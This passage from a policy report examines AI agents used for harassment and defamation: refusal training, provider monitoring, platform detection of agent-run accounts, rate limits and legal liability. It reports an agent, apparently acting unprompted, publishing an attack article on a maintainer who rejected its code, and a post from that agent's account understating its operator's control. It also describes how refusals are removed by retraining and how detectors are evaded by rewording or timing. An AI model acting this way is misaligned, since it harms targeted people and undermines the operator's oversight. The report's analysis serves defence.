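A general safety instruction might help in such cases. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told agents to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusals on AgentHarm rose from 49% to 83%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1% to 33%. A determined attacker would delete the instruction, but makers of agent software could include it by default, and a careless operator might never change it. The test used openly malicious requests, so it does not show whether the instruction would stop an agent from retaliating unprompted.

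Providers can also monitor what an agent does, whatever its operator asked for. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. Such a monitor could in principle detect an agent that switches from fixing code to researching the maintainer who rejected its code. The model's system card reports no test of this situation. It would also be hard to distinguish such an attack from ordinary criticism of a maintainer's decision.

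### Open-weight models and switching providers

Trained refusals are the only one of these safeguards that remains with an open-weight model, and retraining can remove most of them. In the experiment by Padhi and colleagues, Llama's refusal rate fell from 11% to 1% after retraining, and its rate of successful harassment rose from 64% to 97%.

Retraining can also weaken refusals in closed models. When the same researchers retrained Gemini through Google's own service, its refusal rate fell from 25% to 5%. However, Google can inspect the training material, block the customer or withdraw the altered model, whereas nobody can recall an open model that an attacker has already downloaded.

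A better open-weight model does not solve this problem, because an attacker can keep using an old one. The attacker might still prefer a commercial model for difficult research, or to avoid the expensive hardware and some of the technical skill needed to run a large model at home.

People who stay with commercial models can switch between them, so the protection that refusals give depends largely on the most permissive model that is good enough for the job. None of these studies measured how often someone refused by one provider succeeds with another, but AgentHarm's 2024 results give some indication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Mistral Large 2 only 1%, so an attacker who could try all three would have been refused by every one of them on at most 1% of the tasks.

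An attacker can also split a campaign across providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the agent's ordinary work. A safeguard that links conversations within one company would not link them to conversations with another provider.

Refusals are therefore likely to work best against people who are not very determined. Someone who is angry after an argument may give up when a chatbot declines, and many stalkers probably don't know how to run a model themselves. The Chinese police teams, by contrast, already seemed to rely mainly on open-weight models run on their own machines. No published study has followed people after a refusal to see how many gave up, reworded the request or went elsewhere. Providers could at least count how many of their own users reworded the request.

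## Detecting and slowing accounts run by agents

Even when a model helps with an attack, the platform that carries its messages may be able to stop them. Platforms rarely see an operator's instructions, but they can use each account's activity to look for accounts run by agents. They can also limit how much any account sends or receives.

### How platforms connect accounts

A single abusive account often looks unremarkable, like the accounts that each sent Maria Ressa one or two explicit tweets. Investigators therefore look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes this usual method, which assumes that real users behave at least somewhat differently from one another.

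Investigators start by listing which accounts posted a particular link, hashtag or sentence, and when. A platform can add each account's creation date, phone number, device and internet connection, most of which outside researchers cannot see. Software then turns these records, which link accounts to actions, into a network that connects any two accounts with enough in common.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains several ways to measure what two accounts have in common. Jaccard similarity divides the number of actions they share by the number of different actions that either one took. If two accounts posted ten different links between them and both posted six of those, their similarity is 0.6. TF-IDF gives rare items more weight, so two accounts that share a rare phrase, such as the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag aimed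 at Sanae Takaichi, count as more alike than two that share the day's main news story.

Investigators can combine the different kinds of similarity in one network or keep each kind in its own layer. Combining them helps find accounts that are slightly alike in many ways, while separate layers make it easier to explain why the software connected two accounts. An algorithm then looks for tightly connected groups, which a person can check.

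A coordinated group may be harmless, since fans of a band and volunteers in an election campaign also post the same things at the same time. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), AI agents can reproduce the patterns of a real information campaign without direct human control. Finding a coordinated group therefore doesn't prove that a person organised it.

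### When agents vary their wording

An agent can write the same accusation 50 ways. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much such rewording helps a campaign hide. They took real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels and added 5, 10 or 20 fake channels whose posts a language model wrote. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day, plus one or four that promoted a fictional claim.

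Most of their detectors scored each pair of channels with this formula:

*w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)*

c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Two channels with 10 posts each and 4 matches score 0.4, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 40 matches score only 0.04. Without this correction, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaign's channels because they all covered the same events. A channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest connections.

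The table shows each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector compared | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
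| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (claims with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, vague claims) |

A detector that looked for shared links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped posting links. An operator can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort.

Comparing meaning worked much better, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But the scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns make the detector look more useful than it is. On average, no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, it also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. These false alarms affected about 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

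Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, so the test does not show how well the method would find accounts that reply to one person. Harassment may be harder to detect, because accounts like those that abused Ressa may send only one or two explicit messages in total, while even the quiet channels promoted their claim every day. But a platform can start with everyone who contacted the target. It would still have to separate the agents from real people who are angry with her.

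Detection may become harder as more people use AI to write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for every channel. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and the detector's AUC fell to about 0.6. It wrongly flagged some channels, including ordinary ones that had picked up the campaign's claims.

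### Signals that rewording does not change

An agent can rewrite its posts, but it can't change the date its account was created. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* tested a classifier that used only account age, follower counts, profile details and the structure of the account's name. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, the classifier had a precision of 93% and a recall of 89%. When the researcher made the bots' posts look more human, the AUC of a separate text-based classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The account-history classifier's performance necessarily stayed the same because it did not use the posts.

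The data are old and don't represent ordinary users well. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, and many had thousands of followers. A student who joined last week and has 30 followers may look more like the bots than like these people. Attackers can also buy or steal old accounts. For stolen accounts, the paper suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour instead.

Timing can reveal automation even when the content does not. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) describes a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that used the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. It is zero for an account that posts exactly every 30 minutes and much higher for someone who posts five times over lunch and then not until the next day. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of regular activity was also timing evidence. But an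 operator can add random delays, and an agent that writes only when its target posts will partly copy a human rhythm. A newspaper that schedules its posts may look more automated than these agents.

Agents' names and activity may also show that they share an operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for four signs of this on Moltbook: identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differed only by a number, and agents that commented on their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one sign, but only 20 agents showed three or more. Nobody knows how many agents shared an operator, so these figures don't show how often the signs are wrong. Many of the agents probably had no reason to hide, and an operator who wanted to hide could easily avoid numbered names.

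### Recognising text written by a model

A platform could also check whether a model wrote the messages. Detectors usually give a passage a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why a threshold that works for an essay can fail on an insult. The score is an average over the passage's tokens, and an average of only a few tokens varies more. If the average score for human writing stays the same at every length, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags is:

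*False-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))*

Here n is the length of the text, n₀ is the length the threshold was set for, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of z depends on the intended error rate and is about 2.33 for 1%. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens would wrongly flag about 12% at 50 tokens.

The detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens when it used a threshold meant to give a 5% error rate at 200 tokens. Two other detectors gave human text lower scores as passages got shorter, so they wrongly flagged few short human texts but missed nearly all the machine-written ones.

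Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each text length, which kept the average share of human texts wrongly flagged at about 5%. Binoculars, the best of the three detectors, caught 59% of AI-written texts at 200 tokens but only 11% at 10 tokens. Given 1,000 10-token insults from people and 1,000 from models, it would flag about 50 of the human ones and 105 of the AI ones. Errors also varied with the type of writing. At 50 tokens, one detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from a news collection, using the same threshold for both.

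Detectors' low error rates on long texts may not carry over to social media. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors rarely flagged essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but one detector's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident results. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors whose thresholds had been set for a 1% error rate on benchmark text, and measured higher error rates on ordinary web pages.

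Judging a whole account is easier than judging one message. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained classifiers on model-written imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users. On messages from a separate collection of real Twitter bots, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.72. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised the best AUC to 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

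The Twitter bots were easy cases because they used older models and researchers had found them through messages that revealed them as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text was harder to recognise when it came from a larger model or from a model that had seen examples of the user's earlier conversations. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) reports that detection becomes much less reliable when an attacker privately retrains a model.

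Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not distinguish agents from people, because it would also flag a person who used a chatbot to translate a post or a dissident who used one to disguise their writing style. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their classifiers for automatic bans, and Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

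### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and agents run 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 900 agents and 9,990 people, so only about 8% of its flags are right. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of people.

High precision in a study can be misleading because precision depends on how common bots are among the accounts tested. Bots made up 43% of the accounts in the account-history study, and its results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of people. With the same error rates on a platform where one account in 1,000 is a bot, its precision would fall from 93% to less than 2%.

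*MAG-Bot* (2026), which uses several language models to examine an account, has a similar problem. It found 83% of bots, compared with 60% for a single model, and 78% of the accounts it flagged were bots. But its overall accuracy was only 70%. These figures imply that most of the test accounts were bots and that the system wrongly flagged more than half of the real people. Its developers also told it to be more suspicious of academic and advocacy accounts with little personal detail, which would include an activist who keeps her family out of her posts because of harassment.

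A second check can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, 810 agents and about 100 people remain flagged, and 89% of the flags are correct. In practice the mistakes will probably overlap, because both checks may wrongly flag a new account with few followers.

Platforms can also make a larger share of their flags correct by waiting for a target to complain and then checking only the accounts that contacted her. Suppose 400 strangers have written to her this week and agents run half of those accounts. The same detector would flag 180 agents and two people, so 99% of its flags would be right. If only ten of the 400 were agents, it would flag nine agents and about four people. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on how many of the accounts are run by agents, which is what the platform is trying to find out.

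X removed 42,000 suspected bot accounts in a July campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In September, Ngugi (2026) reported in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* that the crackdown was increasingly catching genuine users. Without a count of those mistakes, the number of removals doesn't show how accurately X identifies bots.

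### Limits on senders and limits for recipients

A platform can limit how many messages an account sends without knowing who runs it. But a limit on each account does little to protect the target of a coordinated attack. If each account may send a stranger five messages a day, 200 accounts can still send her 1,000. Lowering the limit to one message would force the attacker to use 1,000 accounts to send as many. Verifying a new account on X costs an average of 10 cents, so the extra 800 would cost $80.

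A limit on how many messages the target receives from strangers works no matter how many accounts the attacker runs. If she accepts at most 20 a day and the attacker sends 1,000, the limit blocks 98% of them. However, 20 threats a day are still frightening, and the attacker can also send messages to her accounts on other platforms. The limit also doesn't stop an article that tells other people lies about her.

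The attacker could also use the limit to stop welcome messages from reaching her. Suppose that each day, ten welcome messages from strangers compete with 1,000 hostile ones for the 20 places. If the platform picks at random, one welcome message gets through about every five days. A journalist could miss a source, and a freelance designer could lose a client.

It would be better to put the remaining messages in a separate folder that the target never has to open. A friend could look through it for her, and the threats would still be available as evidence. The platform could also give the 20 places to older accounts first, but then a frightened source who had just opened an account would have to wait.

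GitHub, the code-hosting service that MJ Rathbun used, has introduced both kinds of limit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a cap on how many pull requests (proposed changes) an outsider can have open in one project. Pull requests from a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub acknowledges that the cap doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects, and is looking for ways to detect this.

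The closest thing to a recipient limit is an older GitHub feature. *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a setting that lets maintainers restrict for 24 hours who can comment, open issues (reports of bugs and other problems) or propose changes. They can allow only existing users, previous contributors or collaborators. Opening more accounts during that time doesn't help an attacker, but an agent could come back the next day.

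In February 2026, GitHub added a lasting setting that lets a project accept proposed changes only from its collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). It later extended the option to issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026).

Little published evidence shows that these limits work. GitHub quotes maintainers who like the cap on proposed changes, including one from the OpenClaw project, but gives no before-and-after figures. Those maintainers were also dealing with too much code, not abuse. The cap would have let MJ Rathbun open its single request to matplotlib. Accepting changes only from collaborators would have blocked the request and perhaps prevented the quarrel, but it would also have shut out the newcomers for whom Scott Shambaugh had written up the task. Neither setting could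 have stopped the agent from publishing an article on its own website.

### Making accounts harder to get

Sender limits would work better if accounts cost more. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees to deter botnets. In the earlier example, the attacker bought 300 new accounts in a month for $30. A $1 fee per account would add $300 to the $537 cost of the agent's campaign. An attacker imitating the pattern of abuse against Ressa with about 4,300 accounts would pay $4,300 more, but a stalker using three accounts would pay just $3 more.

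The fee would also affect everyone else. Some people can afford a dollar less easily than others, and a card payment could link an anonymous account to a name. Phone verification has similar drawbacks and costs attackers too little to deter them much.

Platforms can also ask for proof that a person runs the account. When X's systems flag an account as a possible bot, X now asks the user for a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID check, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X plans to let users wave a hand in front of the camera instead.

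A check like this shows that someone was present when it took place, but not who writes the messages. An operator could pass the check and hand the account back to an agent a minute later. One person could also pass it for many accounts unless the platform compared results across accounts, which might require it to store people's faces. Agents can already hire people online for small tasks, so some attackers could pay strangers to pass the checks. The checks would still make a campaign slower and more expensive, and X could repeat them.

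Schroeder and colleagues call proof of personhood "no panacea" because millions of people have no identification, biometrics threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously. In principle, a separate organisation could confirm that each user is a different person without telling the platform who they are. Dissidents would still have to trust that organisation, and a government might demand its records.

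### Rules that require a person

Some open-source projects ban agents from taking part on their own. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* does not allow bots or agents to open issues, propose changes or comment. Contributors may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments, and the form for proposed changes includes a question about AI use. The maintainers close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks and may ban people whose irresponsible use of AI harms the project.

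In its *AI Policy*, NumPy also requires a person to check and submit generated code, and asks contributors not to let AI speak for them except for translation or grammar. The Carpentries, in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, rejects contributions from agents partly because it considers them a security risk. It advises maintainers who suspect a violation to ask for changes, an explanation or human review, which is a sensible first step when they might be wrong.

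Such bans are not yet typical. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular projects and organisations, of which 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, and 43.4% made the human contributor accountable. Of the 188 countermeasures recorded against low-quality AI contributions, the most common was to close requests aggressively (48.4%), and bans on fully autonomous agents made up 13.8%.

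Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require, not whether they work. The matplotlib case suggests one limitation. The project already required a person who understood the change, and MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh after he enforced that rule. MJ Rathbun also made it obvious that it was an agent. An agent posing as a student might have got its code accepted, and a maintainer who wrongly accused a real student of being an agent would drive away the kind of person the project wants.

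Still, a written rule lets maintainers close a request without a long argument and shows that the decision isn't personal. It also gives operators who read it a reason to keep their agents away.

### What the limits cost other people

All of these measures also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. The table shows which of these people each measure is likely to affect.

| Measure | Anonymous speakers | Newcomers | Welcome contact |
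|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each sender | Little effect | Can't write to many people at first if new accounts get lower limits | Slows volunteers who answer many questions |
| Limit for the recipient | Harder to reach a journalist from a new account | First messages may go unread | Tips, job offers and support may get lost |
| Fee or phone number for each account | Payment or phone records may reveal them | Some can't afford it or have no suitable phone | Fewer people can get in touch |
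| Proof that a person runs the account | A face or identity record could expose them | Shuts out people without the right documents or device | May block useful automated accounts |
| Ban on autonomous agents | Little effect if pseudonyms are allowed | Honest beginners may face suspicion | Loses some useful code |

Some people also depend on software to take part. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a personal AI that discloses it is an AI could help people who lack time or don't speak the language well. A rule against hidden agents would affect these people less than a rule against all agents.

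The person under attack can reasonably accept some of these drawbacks for herself. A councillor might close her inbox to strangers for a week and reopen it when the messages stop. If the platform imposed the same restriction on every councillor, residents could no longer write to any of them about a broken street light.

### When attackers trigger the limits

Platforms often act on complaints, and an agent can write complaints as easily as insults. Suppose a platform restricts an account after 50 people report it. An attacker with 200 accounts could get four targets restricted, even if each account may complain only once. If the platform raised the threshold to 500, the attacker would need 300 more accounts, which would cost about $30, but a real victim with 100 supporters could no longer get an abuser restricted. The Chinese operators who reported dissidents apparently understood this weakness.

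Attackers could also abuse other safeguards. If complaints could trigger a check like X's, an attacker could force an anonymous critic to choose between showing her face and losing her account. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They warn that if the shields learn from shared user feedback, swarms could approve their own propaganda and report legitimate opponents.

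Platforms could count complaints from connected accounts as one complaint, using the similarity networks they already use to find campaigns. But a victim's friends may all report the same message within an hour, and they would look connected too. A person should therefore read the reported messages in context before the platform restricts anyone, especially if the accused person was answering abuse. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to tell users promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with mistakes.

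When a user complains about an account, the platform can immediately hide that account from the user, which requires no proof and does little harm if the complaint is false. It can then take more time to decide whether to restrict the account for everyone else. If an attacker used 200 accounts to file false complaints, the platform would hide the target's posts from only those accounts, and everyone else could still read them while a moderator reviewed the case.

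## Holding operators and providers responsible

Hiding an account spares the target its messages, but it doesn't undo the harm already done, and the attacker can open another account. To get compensation or see anyone punished, the target needs a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Existing law covers much of this when a person ordered the attack, but it works less well when an agent attacked unprompted or nobody can find its operator.

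### When a person orders the attack

The US federal cyberstalking law, section 2261A of title 18 of the US Code, requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes. The attacker must also use the mail, the internet or something similar for a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts that show a continuing purpose. The conduct must either put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause or be reasonably expected to cause "substantial emotional distress".

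Someone who tells an agent to threaten his former girlfriend every day clearly intends to harass her. A hundred threats over a month form a pattern whether he types them or schedules them, so he would probably fail if he argued that he gave one instruction and therefore committed one act.

Liability under England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 depends less on intent. The Act forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person knows or *ought to know* that it does. A person ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. If there is one target, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions. More serious offences require fear of violence, or serious alarm or distress that substantially affects the victim's daily life. Targets can also sue for damages under the Act.

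Repeated messages can be enough for a conviction in the United States. Between December 2021 and July 2022, James Catalano sent hundreds of disparaging messages to a man whose daughter had died in the Parkland school shooting. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and received 12 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fresno Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking*. At 200 messages a day, the agent in the earlier cost estimate could send that many in a few days.

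### The prosecution of James Florence

In July 2025, a federal judge in Boston sentenced James Florence Jr., an IT professional, to nine years in prison for a harassment campaign. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms and more than a dozen victims, all women he knew. He impersonated them, broke into their accounts and published their addresses. He also posted thousands of fake sexual images, and prosecutors said he used generative AI to make some of them.

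Florence also built at least three chatbots in one woman's name on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he gave them her personal and professional details. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

These chatbots only answered people who wrote to them, so they were not agents, but they could expose her to strangers while Florence was asleep. He had also automated a little of the monitoring by setting up alerts for when a data aggregation site changed its information about two of the other victims.

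Prosecutors were able to bring ordinary cyberstalking charges against Florence without a special law. The statement of facts supporting those charges lists the chatbots alongside the fake profiles and stolen photographs. It is impossible to tell how much the AI added to the sentence, because much of the conduct predated the use of chatbots and Florence also pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse material.

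Florence had concealed his identity with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, and foreign email providers that kept no logs or ignored American investigators. Much of the evidence came from his home and devices, where investigators found the images he had posted and files of passwords connected with his victims. Such a search requires a suspect, and while all of these victims knew Florence, an AI agent's target may never have met its operator.

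He was arrested in September 2024, about 16 years after the abuse began, but the arrest did not remove the material. Some of the impersonation accounts were still public in February 2025, and Twitter had refused a request to take one down.

### A single false article

Stalking laws fit a campaign better than a single article, which may count as only one act. The target of an article would more likely sue for defamation. She would generally have to show that someone published a false statement of fact about her to at least one other person and was at fault. Defamation in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, but the Constitution limits it. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, or a lack of reasonable care.

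English law favours the claimant more. The statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. But she generally does not have to prove fault, and the publisher has to prove that the statement is true.

Suppose a man tells an agent to write something that will drive away his former business partner's clients, and the model invents a fraud conviction. He did not know about the false claim, but he published it without checking, using software well known for making things up. An American court would probably find this negligent, which is enough fault for a defamation claim if she is a private person. If she were a public figure, he would have a better chance of avoiding liability, because she would have to prove at least recklessness, and a failure to check does not prove that by itself.

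Defamation law does not cover many of the statements that hurt people. Insults and guesses about motives often count as opinion. The claim that Scott Shambaugh felt threatened by AI might be opinion, while an invented detail about his conduct might not be. True statements are not defamatory either, so someone whose real address appears online has to rely on stalking or privacy law.

### When nobody ordered the attack

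MJ Rathbun's operator said they had neither ordered the article about Shambaugh nor read it before it appeared. If that is true, they did not intend to harass him, and the federal cyberstalking law would not apply. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem about agents that break into computers. He told a Senate hearing that having to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking and other criminal laws. England's "ought to know" test might reach a careless operator, but only if the agent made at least two posts and a court treated them as the operator's own conduct.

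That leaves negligence. The target would have to show that the operator owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone was careless:

*B < P × L*

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm. Failing to take the precaution is careless if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

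An operator's obvious precaution is to read any post about a named person before the agent publishes it. Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, which costs $2.50 at $30 an hour. If one such post in 1,000 caused $10,000 of harm, the expected harm would be $10 per post, four times the cost of reading it. These figures are invented, but reading costs so little that it can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely.

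The operator's best defence is that they could not have foreseen the attack, which Shambaugh called the first of its kind. But the agent had a combative personality file and permission to publish without asking. According to The Decoder, the operator wrote, "On a day-to-day basis, I do very little guidance", and told the agent, "Respond how you want". An operator who set up a similar agent today would find it harder to use this defence, because the case is now well known.

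The operator's legal position gets worse after publication, because they kept the agent running and left the article online even after the agent told them about the negative reaction. Under a traditional American rule, someone who knows that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and unreasonably fails to remove it, can become liable for its continued publication. A court would have to extend that rule to an agent's blog and determine when the operator read the article.

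A negligence claim might fail even if the operator was clearly careless. American courts often hesitate to award damages for distress or lost income in negligence cases without physical injury, and they usually do not let plaintiffs use a negligence claim to avoid the limits on defamation claims. The operator's carelessness may therefore matter most as proof of fault in a defamation case, where Shambaugh would still have to identify a false statement of fact.

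Employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they supervised them well. This rule doesn't directly cover AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and so cannot itself commit a legal wrong. A court could reach a similar result by treating everything the agent posts as the operator's own publication.

MJ Rathbun's operator could have shut down the program, cancelled its access to GitHub or required approval for each post. A post from MJ Rathbun's account, reproduced by The Shamblog, greatly understated this power. It argued against comparing operators to employers, claiming that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee but an operator can do little except add a note to the prompt.

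### When an AI company's own product makes the accusation

Courts have ruled more on chatbots and AI search than on agents. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the links, began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating most of the false claims about the publisher and a related company or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

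*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated search engines as indirect participants in any harm. A search engine that links to a false article is liable only if it fails to act after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because it considered the overviews Google's own words.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The overviews summarised the search results in new language, under headings that none of the sources used. They also contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages, including a supposed connection with companies involved in fraud. The page cited first did not mention the publishers. No other website had made the claims, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue if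 Google were not responsible.

Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the links. The court answered that a casual reader may take a complete answer at face value. It also rejected the comparison with ordinary search, because people need search to use the internet, while an AI summary is a convenience. Google could also have checked the summary against its sources without contacting anyone. The publishers' lawyer had complained by letter and email on 2 February, and Google had directed him to an online form. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar summary.

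The publishers won only part of their case. Google had to prove the truth of factual claims that could damage the publishers' reputation, and it could not. But the court did not consider an alleged link with a debt collection agency damaging enough to put that burden on Google. It also rejected a complaint about a sentence that appeared in neither overview.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a lower court, and Google plans to appeal, according to *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026). Other German courts have moved in a similar direction. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation among other things, to a chatbot's fabrication. A Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false. A court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition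 law and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging, though they rest on different laws and the federal court could still disagree.

A Georgia state court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, ruling for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist who asked about a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. Unlike Walters, who sought damages, the publishers in Munich sought an order to stop the claims, which does not require proof of fault in Germany.

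### Why an agent's operator is a different defendant

When a chatbot makes an error about someone, usually no one meant to harm that person. The company designs the product, puts its name on it and shows the answer to a user who may have asked an innocent question. By contrast, a person who orders an agent to attack someone chooses the victim, the accounts and often the accusation. The model's provider supplies a component and may not know where the text goes.

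The Munich reasoning therefore fits an agent only in part. If the model invents a criminal conviction, the provider's system is still the source of the false claim. But the provider has not presented the text to the public as its own answer, and the target can sue the operator, so the concern about leaving victims with no one to sue is weaker unless the operator is untraceable. If an AI search tool repeats a false claim from a planted article, as in the experiments by Guerra and colleagues, the claim does exist in a source. A court would then have to decide whether rewording the claim is enough to make it the search company's own.

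The Munich court also gave an AI's opinion less protection because it came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. Applied to agents, this reasoning could oddly give a malicious operator who ordered an insulting article a stronger claim to free expression than a careless one who never read it, because the malicious operator could more easily claim the article as a personal opinion.

### What US law protects platforms from

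Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a provider or user of an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Hosting MJ Rathbun's article would therefore probably not make GitHub liable for defamation, even after a complaint. The protection does not cover federal crimes, and a platform loses it for material it helped create.

The agent's operator would struggle to use the same protection. They would need to argue that the article came from someone else, but Section 230 refers to another "person or entity", and an agent is legally neither.

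The provider's liability is less clear. A model that writes a false accusation seems to create at least part of it, in which case Section 230 would not protect the provider. The provider could argue that the operator's prompt produced the content. Eastland (October 2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue agents, partly because both the developer and the user shape a model's behaviour.

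The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires American platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Florence's victims could have used it to get some of the pictures removed, but not the chatbots that gave out an address. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects platforms from liability for material their users post only if they act promptly once they know it is illegal. People can abuse both laws by filing reports in bad faith.

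### Proposals to change the law

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to covering an unprompted attack. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the announcement of the bill's outline on 19 November, mentioned safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but not this kind of liability.

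If the draft covered damage to reputation, someone in Shambaugh's position could sue the company behind the model without finding the operator. He would still need to know which model wrote the article, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several. An attack that a person ordered might not count as unintended. The bill focuses on the most powerful models, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

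Other proposals divide the responsibility differently:

- Senator Josh Hawley wants AI firms to pay for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. That division would suit harassment well, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Chris Murphy as covering hacking.
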